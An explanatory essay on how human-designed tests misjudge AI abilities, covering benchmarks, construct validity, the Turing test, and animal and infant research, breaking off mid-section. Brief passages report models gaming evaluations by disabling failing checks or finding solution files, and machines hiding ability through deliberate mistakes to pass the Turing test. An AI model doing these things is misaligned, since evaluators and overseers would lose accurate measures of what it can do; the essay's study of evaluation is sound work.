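# How tests designed by humans can misjudge machine intelligence

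## What a test assumes about the one who takes it

People learn what an AI system can do largely by testing it, using tests that humans designed and often adapted from human exams and puzzles. A score on such a test is evidence of an ability, but it also depends on the test's conditions and how well they suit the test-taker. A test that works for one kind of mind can therefore underrate another kind, overrate it, or measure something else in it. This problem arises even between two attempts by the same person.

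A teacher asks a student to multiply 47 by 86 in her head. The student works out that six 47s are 282 and eighty 47s are 3,760, but she drops a carried digit while adding them and answers 3,942. The teacher gives her a pen and paper, and she does the problem again and gets the correct answer, 4,042, without having learned anything about multiplication in between.

How to interpret the wrong answer depends on what the teacher wanted to find out. The first attempt was a sound test of mental arithmetic, and it showed that the student could not do this sum in her head. But it was a misleading test of whether she knows how to multiply, because it also required her to hold two intermediate results in memory while adding them. Her mark is zero in either case, so the teacher could find out whether she knew how to multiply only by changing the conditions and asking again. Millière and Rathkopf (2026),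 in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use a similar student as an example of failure caused by a processing limit, and they argue that researchers tend to overlook such limits when they test language models.

### The vocabulary of testing

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school math word problems, and a system earns a mark for each exactly correct final answer. Designers use such tasks mainly to measure a *construct*, the general ability they want to learn about. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes GSM8K's construct as multi-step mathematical reasoning.

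Nobody can measure a construct directly, the way a nurse can measure a person's height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses this contrast to explain why test designers need the notion of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test's scores reflect the construct and not something else. A history exam in very small print has little construct validity if half the candidates lose marks through poor eyesight. Researchers can check for construct validity by comparing benchmarks. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks ought to rise and fall together from model to model, and they ought to correlate more closely with each other than either does with scores on a geography quiz. If every benchmark correlates equally well with every other, researchers have little ground for saying that the mathematics benchmarks measure anything specifically mathematical.

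*Performance* is what a system does on a test, such as the student's 3,942. *Competence* is what it can do under ideal conditions, whether or not a test shows it; the student could multiply all along. The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies it to machines. In Firestone's examples, a native English speaker who blurts out "swimmed" still knows how to conjugate the verb, whereas someone who speaks only English and cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so.

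A test whose correct answers all happen to be very common words would, in a sense, be ideal for a model that favours common words, but the model's high score would be luck. Millière and Rathkopf therefore speak of "fair testing conditions" rather than "ideal" ones, meaning that nothing irrelevant interferes with the ability being tested.

An *auxiliary demand* is something a task requires that is not part of the ability being tested. If a mathematics question gives marks only for answers in a strictly formatted data file, formatting skill is an auxiliary demand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, took the idea from developmental psychology, where researchers have long debated whether a young child lacks an ability or merely cannot cope with the experiment. Millière and Rathkopf would not count the student's missing pen as an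 auxiliary demand in the strict sense, because it added no separate task and only left her with too little working space for the main one. The difference matters mostly when fixing the test, because a tester removes an extra demand by changing the question and a shortage by allowing more working space or time.

Finally, a *scaffold*, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it inputs, memory and tools and carries out its actions. A scaffold for programming, for instance, shows the model a project's files, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, states that anyone who tests an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) is testing the model and its scaffold together.

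### How a language model takes a test

A language model is a program that computes how a text is likely to continue. To test one, an evaluator's software sends it a prompt containing the question and usually some instructions. A tokenizer first cuts this text into tokens (short words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks) and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The model uses the sequence of numbers to compute a probability for every token on the list. The software picks one of the likely tokens and appends it to the text, and the model computes again from the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of its answer or the answer reaches a length limit. The software then passes the answer to a marker, which may be a simple program that compares it with a key, a second language model with a marking scheme, or a person. The usual score is the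 share of questions that the marker counts as correct.

The model can use whatever it has written so far when it produces the next token. Written intermediate steps can therefore help a model in roughly the way paper helped the student, and demanding an immediate answer is a little like demanding mental arithmetic. Millière and Rathkopf draw this comparison and call it loose.

Language models often choose among likely tokens partly by chance, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Evaluators therefore run several trials and must decide how to combine the results. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task in 75% of trials. If the trials are independent, the agent passes a three-trial test about 42% of the time when every trial must succeed, and about 98% of the time when one success is enough.

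Other settings matter too. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from a network in which nine countries and the European Union develop common methods of testing AI. It recommends that evaluators record the wording of the prompt, how much reasoning the model may do before it answers, whether its safeguards are on, and which company's servers run it, since two providers may offer the same model with materially different capabilities. Exam boards have no equivalent of most of these decisions, because they can't configure a human candidate.

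### Failing with the ability, passing without it

A test-taker can fail a test despite having the ability it is meant to measure. A student who knows the material, for example, may freeze in the exam. For machines, the cause can be mundane. Anthropic describes a fault found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer tasks. If a task requires an agent to write a script but doesn't specify where to save it, and the marking software checks only one location, an agent that saves a good script elsewhere fails.

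A test-taker can also pass without the ability, as a student can by copying the answers. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioner's face, with no intention to deceive. NAAIMES lists several ways a model can do this: it may look up the benchmark's answers on the internet, find a solution file that someone left in the test environment, or disable the checks that its program was failing. A model may also have seen the questions in its training data, in which case it might be answering from memory.

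A single result therefore shows little by itself, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about both passes and failures. A result's value as evidence depends on how often a test-taker without the ability would pass and how often one with the ability would fail. Examiners have a fair idea of both rates for human candidates, but they may know neither for a new kind of AI system.

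Researchers disagree about which of the errors is more worrying. Millière and Rathkopf observe that psychologists who test people are willing to learn from both passes and failures, while researchers who test language models tend to accept a failure as proof of incapacity and to explain away a pass. They see this as a sign of *anthropocentric bias*, the habit of judging another mind by human standards without justifying their use. Its opposite is *anthropomorphic bias*, crediting another mind with human qualities without sufficient evidence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, is more troubled by passes. She thinks that success on a benchmark rarely predicts what a model can do in the real world, and she gives many reasons why scores come out too high. These positions conflict less than they seem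 to, because Mitchell is concerned with companies and headline writers who base sweeping claims on high scores, while Millière and Rathkopf are concerned with sceptical researchers who treat low scores as conclusive. A single benchmark can mislead both groups, since a model may fail some of its questions and pass others for irrelevant reasons.

### Assumptions that every candidate meets

A written history exam requires more than knowledge of history. Candidates also have to see the paper, move a pen, want a good mark, concentrate for three hours and not have seen the questions before. Examiners seldom think about these requirements, and they don't need to when every candidate meets them. If everyone can read the print, eyesight can't explain why one candidate scored 80 and another 50. But it does explain why a blind candidate given the standard printed paper scores zero. Nobody would take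 that zero for ignorance of history, and a sensible school provides the paper in Braille.

An AI system may differ from the usual candidate on all of these points at once, sometimes to its disadvantage and sometimes to its advantage. A model that accepts only text needs a written substitute for every picture, and even a system with a camera receives different input from a person looking at the same photograph. Human vision, as Firestone notes, is sharp and coloured at the centre and blurred towards the edges, while a machine may process an image that is equally sharp throughout. The means of answering may differ too, since image-recognition systems often have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say whatever comes to mind.

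Lack of motivation is a familiar problem in testing animals. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a mark on an animal's body and watches whether the animal uses its reflection to remove it. An animal that recognises itself may leave the mark alone because it does not care. Whether language models have anything like motivation is an open question, but they too can fail to give answers they are capable of giving, because developers train them to decline certain requests. A marking program that scores answers only as right or wrong will count a refusal as wrong. A model does not tire in the third hour of a test, though it may reach a limit on the length of its answer. It may also have seen the questions before, since Mitchell reports that benchmark problems appear in training data rather frequently.

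Examiners also assume that people get the right answers by learning the subject. Very few people could memorise enough past questions to pass a medical licensing exam without learning medicine, so examiners can treat a pass as a sign of abilities the exam didn't test, including good sense about patients. Mitchell argues that a test may be reasonably valid for humans but not for AI systems, because their capacity to memorise answers, or piece them together from similar questions, is so unlike ours. An AI system may get the same mark as a person on the same exam, but the inference from mark to ability relies on facts about people. Measurement invariance, statisticians' formal condition for comparing scores across groups, requires that test-takers of equal ability have an equal chance of answering each item correctly, whatever their group.

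### What depends on the scores

Benchmark scores are the main evidence for claims about progress in AI. Bean and colleagues point out that they also help researchers decide which changes to a model count as improvements, so a benchmark with low construct validity can misdirect research as well as give a false picture of it. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes such evaluations as a common way to measure AI systems, with results that inform decisions about which systems to buy and how to use them. Most of the public sees the scores only in headlines, without the conditions under which the systems were tested.

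In safety decisions, underestimating a model has different consequences from overestimating it. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at attacking computer systems. If a poor set-up hides such an ability, a developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs, and outsiders may be the first to discover what it can do. If the test overstates the ability, the developer wastes time and money on precautions. For a hospital that wants to rely on a model's diagnoses, overestimating the model is the dangerous mistake. NAAIMES warns that evaluators risk significantly misestimating a model unless they put enough work into *elicitation*, which means using prompts, tools, computing budget or tuning to get the model to show what it can do. The same guide notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evidence that evaluations are valid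 and reproducible.

### Where error can enter

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a machine can multiply. If her standard of success is that the machine must pass for a human calculator, she will fail a machine that multiplies without error but faster than a person could. If she borrows a test from a classroom, it may make demands that pupils meet without noticing. Psychologists who study animals and infants have learned to look for such demands. When she compares the machine's score with a pupil's, she assumes that 90% means the same for both.

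The test designer then makes the practical choices. She words the questions and sets a format for the answers, so a machine that has the right product may still lose the mark because of a comma. She decides whether it may write out its working, keep notes or use a calculator. She picks the sums, some of which the machine may have seen before, and writes an answer key, which may contain mistakes. She also chooses the human baseline, which is the human performance she compares with the machine's score. She might recruit accountants or ten-year-olds for this, and let them use paper or not.

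An examiner who gives a machine a multiplication test still has to interpret the result. A machine that gets a hundred products right may have a general method or a very large table of stored answers. Even if the examiner tries to remove every human assumption from the test, it may not be neutral between a machine and a pupil, because she needs some idea of what good multiplication looks like before she can write the first question.

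## The Turing test and the objection Turing raised to it

The best-known test of machine intelligence uses a human as its standard. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer, so he replaced it with a game that a machine could win or lose. He also admitted that a machine that can think might lose the game.

### The imitation game

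Turing first describes the game with three people: a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. He questions them and then must say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to mislead him, while the woman tries to help him, probably by answering truthfully. Everyone types, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't use their voices to tell them apart.

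A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as he was with a man and a woman, so the criterion includes a human baseline. Later in the paper, a man plays the helper against the machine. Modern versions usually give a judge one person and one machine and ask which is the person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. People often treat this figure as a pass mark, although he offered it only as a forecast.

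Turing also described the test outside his 1950 paper. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, traces a restricted form of it to Turing's earlier report "Intelligent Machinery" and notes that he returned to the subject in 1951 and 1952. In the early form, a weak chess player tries to work out whether his opponent is another weak player or a set of written rules. In a 1952 radio discussion of the test, Turing said that the judges should not be experts on machines.

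Because the conversation is typed, the test removes several demands unrelated to intelligence, such as having skin, a face or a voice. Turing thought penalising a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest was as pointless as penalising a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. But the machine still has to pass for a person.

### A strong objection and a partial reply

Turing saw that requiring a machine to imitate a human might be unfair. He wrote that if a man tried to pass for a machine, his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Similarly, he suggested, a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does." He called this objection very strong, but replied that if someone nevertheless builds a machine that plays the game satisfactorily, "we need not be troubled by this objection."

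The reply covers only machines that pass the imitation game. An Olympic swimming medal shows that its winner can swim, but people without medals may be able to swim too. Similarly, passing the game might be enough to show that a machine thinks, but a machine that fails might still think in a way that doesn't look human.

This was less of a problem for Turing than it is for someone testing a particular machine today. He was asking whether any imaginable digital computer would do well in the game, so one success would answer his question, however many other machines failed. An evaluator testing one model has to interpret a failure as well as a success, and Turing's reply to the objection doesn't help her interpret a failure.

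Passing the test can involve answering slowly and making mistakes, as one of the paper's sample exchanges shows. The interrogator tells the witness to add 34957 to 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. The witness has left out the 1 carried from the tens column to the hundreds, much as the student did when she multiplied 47 by 86 in her head.

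Turing doesn't comment on the error or say whether this witness is a man or a machine. Later in the paper, he considers the claim that an interrogator could unmask a machine with arithmetic problems because its answers would be too accurate. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose.

A machine that instantly replied "105721" would be better at addition than this witness but worse at the game. To pass, it has to hide this strength convincingly. Dropping a carry looks human, whereas answering "4" does not, so the machine needs some idea of how people go wrong. That is also an ability, perhaps an impressive one, but the human witness doesn't need it because she makes human mistakes without trying.

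### Seagulls and breakfast cereals

The cognitive scientist Robert French illustrates this kind of unfairness with a story in "Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test" (1990). On a certain island, the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight but can't find a definition that satisfies them, since even a thrown pebble moves through the air. They agree instead to test candidate machines by watching two radar screens, one tracking a seagull and the other the machine. If they can't tell which is which, they will count the machine as flying.

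Anything that passes this test can fly, but aeroplanes, helicopters and bats fail it because none of them moves quite like a seagull. French concluded that the Turing test likewise detects only human intelligence, shaped by a human culture. He accepted that a machine able to pass would be intelligent, but objected that the test was so demanding that only something that had lived in the world as people do could pass.

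To support the second claim, he proposed "subcognitive" questions, which probe associations people have without being aware of them. An interrogator might ask a witness to rate "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the surname of a glamorous film star. Most English speakers have an opinion about these invented words, although nobody has taught them one. The interrogator would put the questions to a sample of people beforehand and then see which witness came closer to their typical answers.

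Peter Turney replied in 2001 that a machine might pick up such associations without living a human life. He answered a sample of French's questions with a program that queried a web search engine and used statistics on which words occur together. This weakens the claim that only lived experience could supply the answers, and language models, which learn from far more text, weaken it further. Turing's 1952 remark also counts against French's interrogator, who arrives with survey results and a plan for catching machines. Neither point undermines the seagull story. A machine that can't rate cereal names as we do has shown only that its associations differ from ours, even if other machines can learn to do it.

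### Whether imitation is worth aiming for

In "Turing Test Considered Harmful" (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that passing the test was not a sensible aim for artificial intelligence and that holding on to it was damaging the field. A team that wants to pass has to spend effort imitating human limitations, even though a useful machine is often one that does what people can't. In a 1998 article, Hayes and Ford compared the pursuit of the test with the history of aviation, in which inventors succeeded once they stopped trying to copy birds.

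I think this is convincing as advice about what to build, but it doesn't settle whether passing the test is good evidence of intelligence. Researchers can learn something from a machine that passes even if passing isn't their goal.

Conversation also has a practical advantage over a benchmark with fixed questions. Those questions can leak into a model's training data, while an interrogator can ask about anything and follow up on the answer. Turing compares his game to an oral exam, which tests whether a candidate understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, a witness has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a winter's day" would do as well, and the witness says nobody wants that comparison. When the interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness replies that the phrase means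 a typical winter's day, not a special one. A memorised commentary on the poem would be unlikely to contain that exchange.

### A machine that has every answer ready

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass even this oral exam. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), he imagined programmers writing out every sensible conversation that could take place within a fixed time, say an hour. When the judge types a first remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and it repeats this process until time runs out. Its answers would be as sensible as the programmers could make them, but the machine only looks them up. Block held that the intelligence on display belongs to the programmers.

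The obvious reply is that nobody could build a lookup table large enough. If a judge could choose among only a thousand sensible remarks at each turn, there would be 10<sup>60</sup> possible sequences of remarks after 20 turns, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber developed this defence in 2007. He argued that no lookup table of the necessary size could fit in the physical universe, so a machine that holds up through a long enough conversation must be producing its answers in some more general way.

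Block had foreseen the point about size, and his argument doesn't depend on anyone building the machine. If the machine is even conceivable, intelligence can't simply be the capacity to give sensible replies, because how a system produces them matters too. Block and Shieber can both be right, since Block refutes a definition of intelligence in terms of conversation, while Shieber defends conversation as evidence of intelligence. Turing didn't define intelligence, and he had already distinguished a sustained performance from an "easy contrivance" such as a switch-operated recording of someone reading a sonnet.

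Shieber's defence is weaker for short tests. A judge who spends five minutes on hobbies and the weather covers only a small part of what people can talk about. A program with a modest stock of replies might pass some of those tests.

### What happened when language models played

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the game with a judge, a person and a machine, and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The judge had five minutes to chat with both on a split screen, knowing that one was a person and the other an AI, and then had to say which was the person (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). The first study recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, and the second recruited 158 people through the online platform Prolific.

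The researchers gave the language models one of two prompts. The first told the model only that it was taking part in a Turing test. The second added the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and its slang. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when it had the persona and 36% when it didn't. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 56% and 38%.

GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and trained network under both prompts, so the gap between 36% and 73% came from telling the model what sort of person to be, not from a difference in underlying intelligence. Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how. That may be a real limitation, but a human witness never has to work this out.

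Whether GPT-4.5 passes without a persona also depends on the pass mark. Judges picked it as the human 36% of the time, so they were right 64% of the time. That is low enough to meet Turing's forecast, in which judges would be right no more than 70% of the time, but GPT-4.5 fails the stricter standard of fooling judges half the time.

Judges who couldn't tell the two witnesses apart would identify the machine as the human about half the time. These judges did so 73% of the time, so they were picking up on some difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. If failing the test were evidence against intelligence, it would count against the real people they mistook for machines.

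The judges mostly made small talk. According to Dolan, they tended to take a witness for human if it made small typing errors, seemed not to know about a topic or answered directly without sounding formal. As with the missing carry, ignorance and error counted in a witness's favour. Bergen doesn't think Turing had these traits in mind, and says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Jones calls it "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*.

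The experiment also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Judges took ELIZA for the human in 23% of games and GPT-4o in 21%, although GPT-4o is far more capable on almost any other measure. The test therefore doesn't track general ability, at least in that range of scores. But ELIZA did not come close to passing. In a follow-up with 205 new participants and fifteen minutes per game, judges took ELIZA for the human in 17% of games, GPT-5 with a persona in 59% and Llama in 56%. Even with the extra time, they couldn't reliably identify the language models.

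*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a smaller experiment of 36 games in Finnish, a setting that the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, and the model met the researchers' preregistered criterion for passing.

That criterion requires no significant difference from chance, which is easier to find when there are few games. The study scores identification as correct verdicts minus incorrect ones, divided by the number of games, which gives 0.03. By the usual calculation, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right about twice as often as they were wrong. The result is good evidence that a model can make competent small talk in Finnish, but it doesn't establish that Finnish judges can do no better than guess.

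### Six tasks and two kinds of judge

In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues tested imitation in other tasks as well as conversation. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI agents on six tasks, and ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. Their preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, describes three language tasks (captioning an image, giving a word associated with another word, and holding a conversation) and three vision tasks (naming an image's main colour, naming three things in a picture, and moving one's gaze over a scene). In most tests, a judge saw a single answer or a finished conversation and decided whether it came from a person or a machine.

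The AI judges in the table are simple classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort answers into two groups. Each cell gives the share of human answers the judges correctly identified as human, then the share of machine answers they correctly identified as machine-made.

| Task | Human judges | Trained AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67% / 46% | 72% / 83% |
| Word association | 58% / 47% | far better than the human judges |
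| Conversation | 66% / 47% | 65% / 67% |
| Main colour | 55% / 61% | worse than the human judges |
| Naming objects | 53% / 63% | 90% / 72% |
| Eye movements | 63% / 50% | 79% / 80% |

Averaged over the two kinds of answer, the human judges were right only 53% to 58% of the time on every task. The trained programs did better on five of the six tasks, even though they saw only single sentences in the conversation task while people saw the whole exchange. But the programs had seen far more labelled examples than the judges. When Zhang and colleagues retrained them on as few examples as the judges had received with feedback, people did better on captions and colours, the two did about equally well on conversation, and the programs still did better on the other three tasks.

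Whether a machine is indistinguishable from a person depends on who is judging. The chatbot Blenderbot was the hardest conversational model for human judges to detect but the easiest for the trained program. In word association, the task closest to French's questions, people could hardly tell human answers from machine ones, but a program that had learned the statistics of both could, much as French's interrogator would with his survey.

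How well a system imitated people also had little to do with how accurate it was. Among the captioning models, GIT scored higher than BLIP on a standard measure of caption quality, but BLIP imitated people better. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a dog so well hidden in a picture that people and a machine all take it for a wolf, so the machine imitates people perfectly while being wrong. They state that they did not set out to measure intelligence, and their results give no reason to treat the scores as a measure of it. Many of the systems were also several years old when the paper appeared, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best systems of 2026 imitate people.

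The team also ran a live version in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo together, and the judges were right every time. The model sometimes announced that it was an AI program when a question was personal or unsafe, so a model can also fail this test because of its trained refusals. Differences in the length and timing of replies may have helped the judges too. When the test used Llama 3 70B with its safeguards switched off, the judges made some mistakes, although they improved as conversations grew longer.

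In one variation of the live game, Zhang and colleagues asked the human witnesses to imitate a machine, the situation Turing had imagined when he raised his objection. The judges still identified all of them as human.

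## How animals and infants are tested fairly

Psychologists who study animals and babies can't explain a task to their subjects or question them, as Turing's interrogator could, so they have to infer abilities from behaviour. They have credited subjects with abilities they lacked and overlooked abilities they had. The methods psychologists developed for catching these mistakes also apply to machines.

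### Hands, trunks and noses

In a string-pulling test, an experimenter ties food to one end of a string and leaves the other end within an animal's reach. Gibbons did badly in early versions, where the strings lay flat on the floor. They have long, hooked fingers suited to swinging from branches, and their thumbs are too far down the hand to pick up a thin string easily. In 1967 Benjamin Beck raised the strings, and his gibbons did much better. Raising the strings removed an auxiliary demand by making them easier to grasp, but the gibbons still had to work out that pulling a string would bring the food.

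Elephants had also done poorly on a kind of problem that chimpanzees could solve. In Wolfgang Köhler's studies, chimpanzees used sticks and boxes to get bananas that hung out of reach, apparently without trial and error. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant* (2011), Foerder, Galloway and colleagues gave three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington bamboo sticks and put fruit on the far side of their bars. None reached for the fruit with a stick, although they used the sticks to scratch themselves and hit the walls.

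The researchers then hung fruit-baited branches from a cable in the yard, and provided something to stand on as well as the sticks. For six sessions the youngest elephant, a seven-year-old called Kandula, failed to get any branch that was out of reach. In the seventh he rolled a large plastic cube under one, put his front feet on the cube and reached up. He later fetched the cube from a passage where it wasn't visible from the yard entrance, and when the researchers replaced it with a tractor tyre, he used that.

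Foerder and colleagues think earlier experimenters treated the trunk as if it were a hand. An elephant also uses the tip of its trunk to smell and feel for food, and the tip curls back when it grips a stick. Kandula's success fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a cube differs from a stick in other ways. The two females never moved their own platform towards the food in 28 sessions. One of them, Kandula's mother, had moved objects several times when she was young and stood on them to reach things, so her failure is poor evidence that she never had the ability.

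Dogs fail the mirror test, but they rely heavily on smell, so in 2017 Alexandra Horowitz tried a scent version. She let dogs sniff canisters containing their own urine, either unaltered or with another smell added. The dogs spent longer sniffing the altered urine. In a second experiment, they also sniffed it for longer than the added smell alone, so novelty could not fully explain their interest.

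Horowitz's test suits a dog's senses better than the mirror test does, but the two may not measure the same thing. An animal that touches the mark it sees in the mirror has connected the reflection with its own body. A dog that lingers over its altered scent may only have noticed a change in a very familiar smell, so it may be able to pass without recognising itself.

### What babies know

Babies may drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't understand gravity, so psychologists use tests that require only looking. In experiments that Firestone describes, infants watched puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated with nothing under it. They looked longer at the floating object, as if it had surprised them. The study he cites tested babies aged four and a half months.

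The psychologist Jean Piaget thought babies under about nine months didn't understand that a hidden object still exists, because they don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth. Many later researchers disagreed, arguing that a baby might know the toy is there but forget to look for it, or be unable to coordinate the movements needed to get it.

*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes a similar misjudgement of dogs. An experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, so researchers concluded that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container had distracted the dogs, and other tests suggest that they can keep track of hidden objects.

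### Passing for the wrong reason

Clever Hans was a horse who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. Sceptics suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans could also answer when the trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 declared his abilities genuine. As Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Pfungst could not stop his own face from giving the answer away, even though he knew what the horse was looking for.

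Pfungst's controls distinguished between two explanations for the horse's correct answers. A horse that was reading the questioner's face, unlike one that could add, would fail when the questioner didn't know the sum. Removing the trainer had been a weaker control, since anyone else who knew the answer could give the cue.

Other animals have passed tests by memorising. In an example from an earlier draft of *Position* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025), chimpanzees earned food by choosing the picture that matched one they had just seen. They were right more than 90% of the time, but further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about particular pictures, not a general rule about matching. In a later study, pigeons memorised answers when there were 24 pictures and switched to a general rule when there were up to 768. *Position* argues that people who evaluate language models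 should adopt the methods of animal research.

Tests can also overestimate infants' abilities. In a 2007 study, babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. They nearly always reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others. In 2012 a second group pointed out that the climber bounced at the top only when the helper was there. When they made it bounce in both scenes, the babies showed no preference.

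The first study's lead author replied in 2015 that the second group's puppets might have made it harder for babies to see what the climber was trying to do. This was a fairness objection, like the one made on behalf of the gibbons. But in 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell tells this story mainly to show how psychologists test one another's explanations, which she thinks happens too rarely in AI.

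### Nim and sign language

Some differences remain after testers make a test fairer. Chimpanzees raised around people don't learn to speak, but they have the wrong vocal tract for it. In the 1970s, researchers led by Herbert Terrace therefore taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed much smaller than that of children with similar experience, and he never learned the grammar needed to build new sentences.

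The chimpanzee Nim could form signs with his hands, so a physical inability to speak or sign doesn't explain why he didn't learn grammar. Firestone concludes that we can more safely say that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Critics blamed Nim's schooling, which involved dozens of teachers, and he was only one chimpanzee. But to support the claim that better teaching would have worked, they would need to show a chimpanzee learning grammar with it.

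### Firestone's rules for machines

In a *species-fair comparison* of two kinds of mind, neither is held back by constraints irrelevant to the ability tested. Firestone proposed three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. His examples come mostly from convolutional neural networks, the image-recognition systems that dominated the 2010s. Later work has changed how some of these examples are interpreted.

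He first suggests giving machines limits like those humans have. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet a network that had called it a cat now calls it a dog. This mistake may not mean that networks see very differently from us, because a network receives every detail in the image file, while a person sees it on a screen through imperfect eyes. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues put a simulated retina in front of several networks and looked for alterations that still fooled them. The altered cats had features that looked doglike to people too, and people who saw such a picture only briefly tended to call it a dog.

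Voudouris and colleagues instead compare the networks to Clever Hans, because a change that people can't see makes their accuracy collapse. They conclude that the networks rely mostly on superficial features such as texture. Elsayed's experiment doesn't refute this, since the alterations that got past the simulated retina were large enough for people to notice. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues found that much subtler alterations also influence people. Asked which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat, people chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even with plenty of time to look. The effect was far weaker in people than in networks.

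Testers can also put humans under the same limits as machines. Some networks confidently label patterns that look meaningless to us. One network, for example, labels a swirl of grey bars a crossword puzzle. It has to choose from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "grey bars". Zhou and Firestone showed people such patterns and made them choose from the network's labels. People chose the same label as the network more often than chance would predict. But in 2020, Marin Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data, ran five new experiments and found much weaker agreement. It depended on the choice of images and labels, and there was none for some kinds of image. The restricted list of answers therefore explains only some of the strange labels.

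Firestone's remaining rule is to align the task with each species, even if this means giving them different materials. Psychologists who study learning reward rats with water, children with stickers and adults with money, because money would not motivate a rat. In a study of vision, Shimon Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical point, when their accuracy drops sharply. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, but the researchers had found those patches by testing people. When Christina Funke and colleagues searched for the patches at which a network's own recognition began to fail, its accuracy also dropped sharply. People and networks still relied on different parts of the picture.

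### Same or different

Firestone also describes a failure that remains even when all his rules are followed. Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks on simple drawings of abstract shapes. The networks easily learned to detect whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they performed at or barely above chance when the task was to detect whether two shapes were the same. People learned one of the problems from six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million.

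Human limitations can't explain why people did better. The networks chose between the same two answers as people, and the drawings didn't obviously favour human vision. Ducklings, pigeons and insects can learn similar tasks. Firestone therefore treats these networks as he treats Nim, but accepts that another test might reveal the ability.

Funke's group later showed that a larger network already trained on photographs could do well on these same-or-different problems. Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers (2022) found that such networks often failed when new drawings looked different from those in training, which suggests that they hadn't learned "same" as a general relation. In 2023, Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues reported that some transformers, a newer type of network, could apply the relation almost perfectly to unfamiliar kinds of image after suitable earlier training. Firestone described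 a real failure of particular networks and training methods, but not of machine vision as a whole.

### Animal tests for language models

Rane and colleagues tried their approach on transitive inference, the ability to conclude that A is bigger than C because A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. Many animals seem to have this ability. A pigeon researcher reports in Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically* that most species tested do well.

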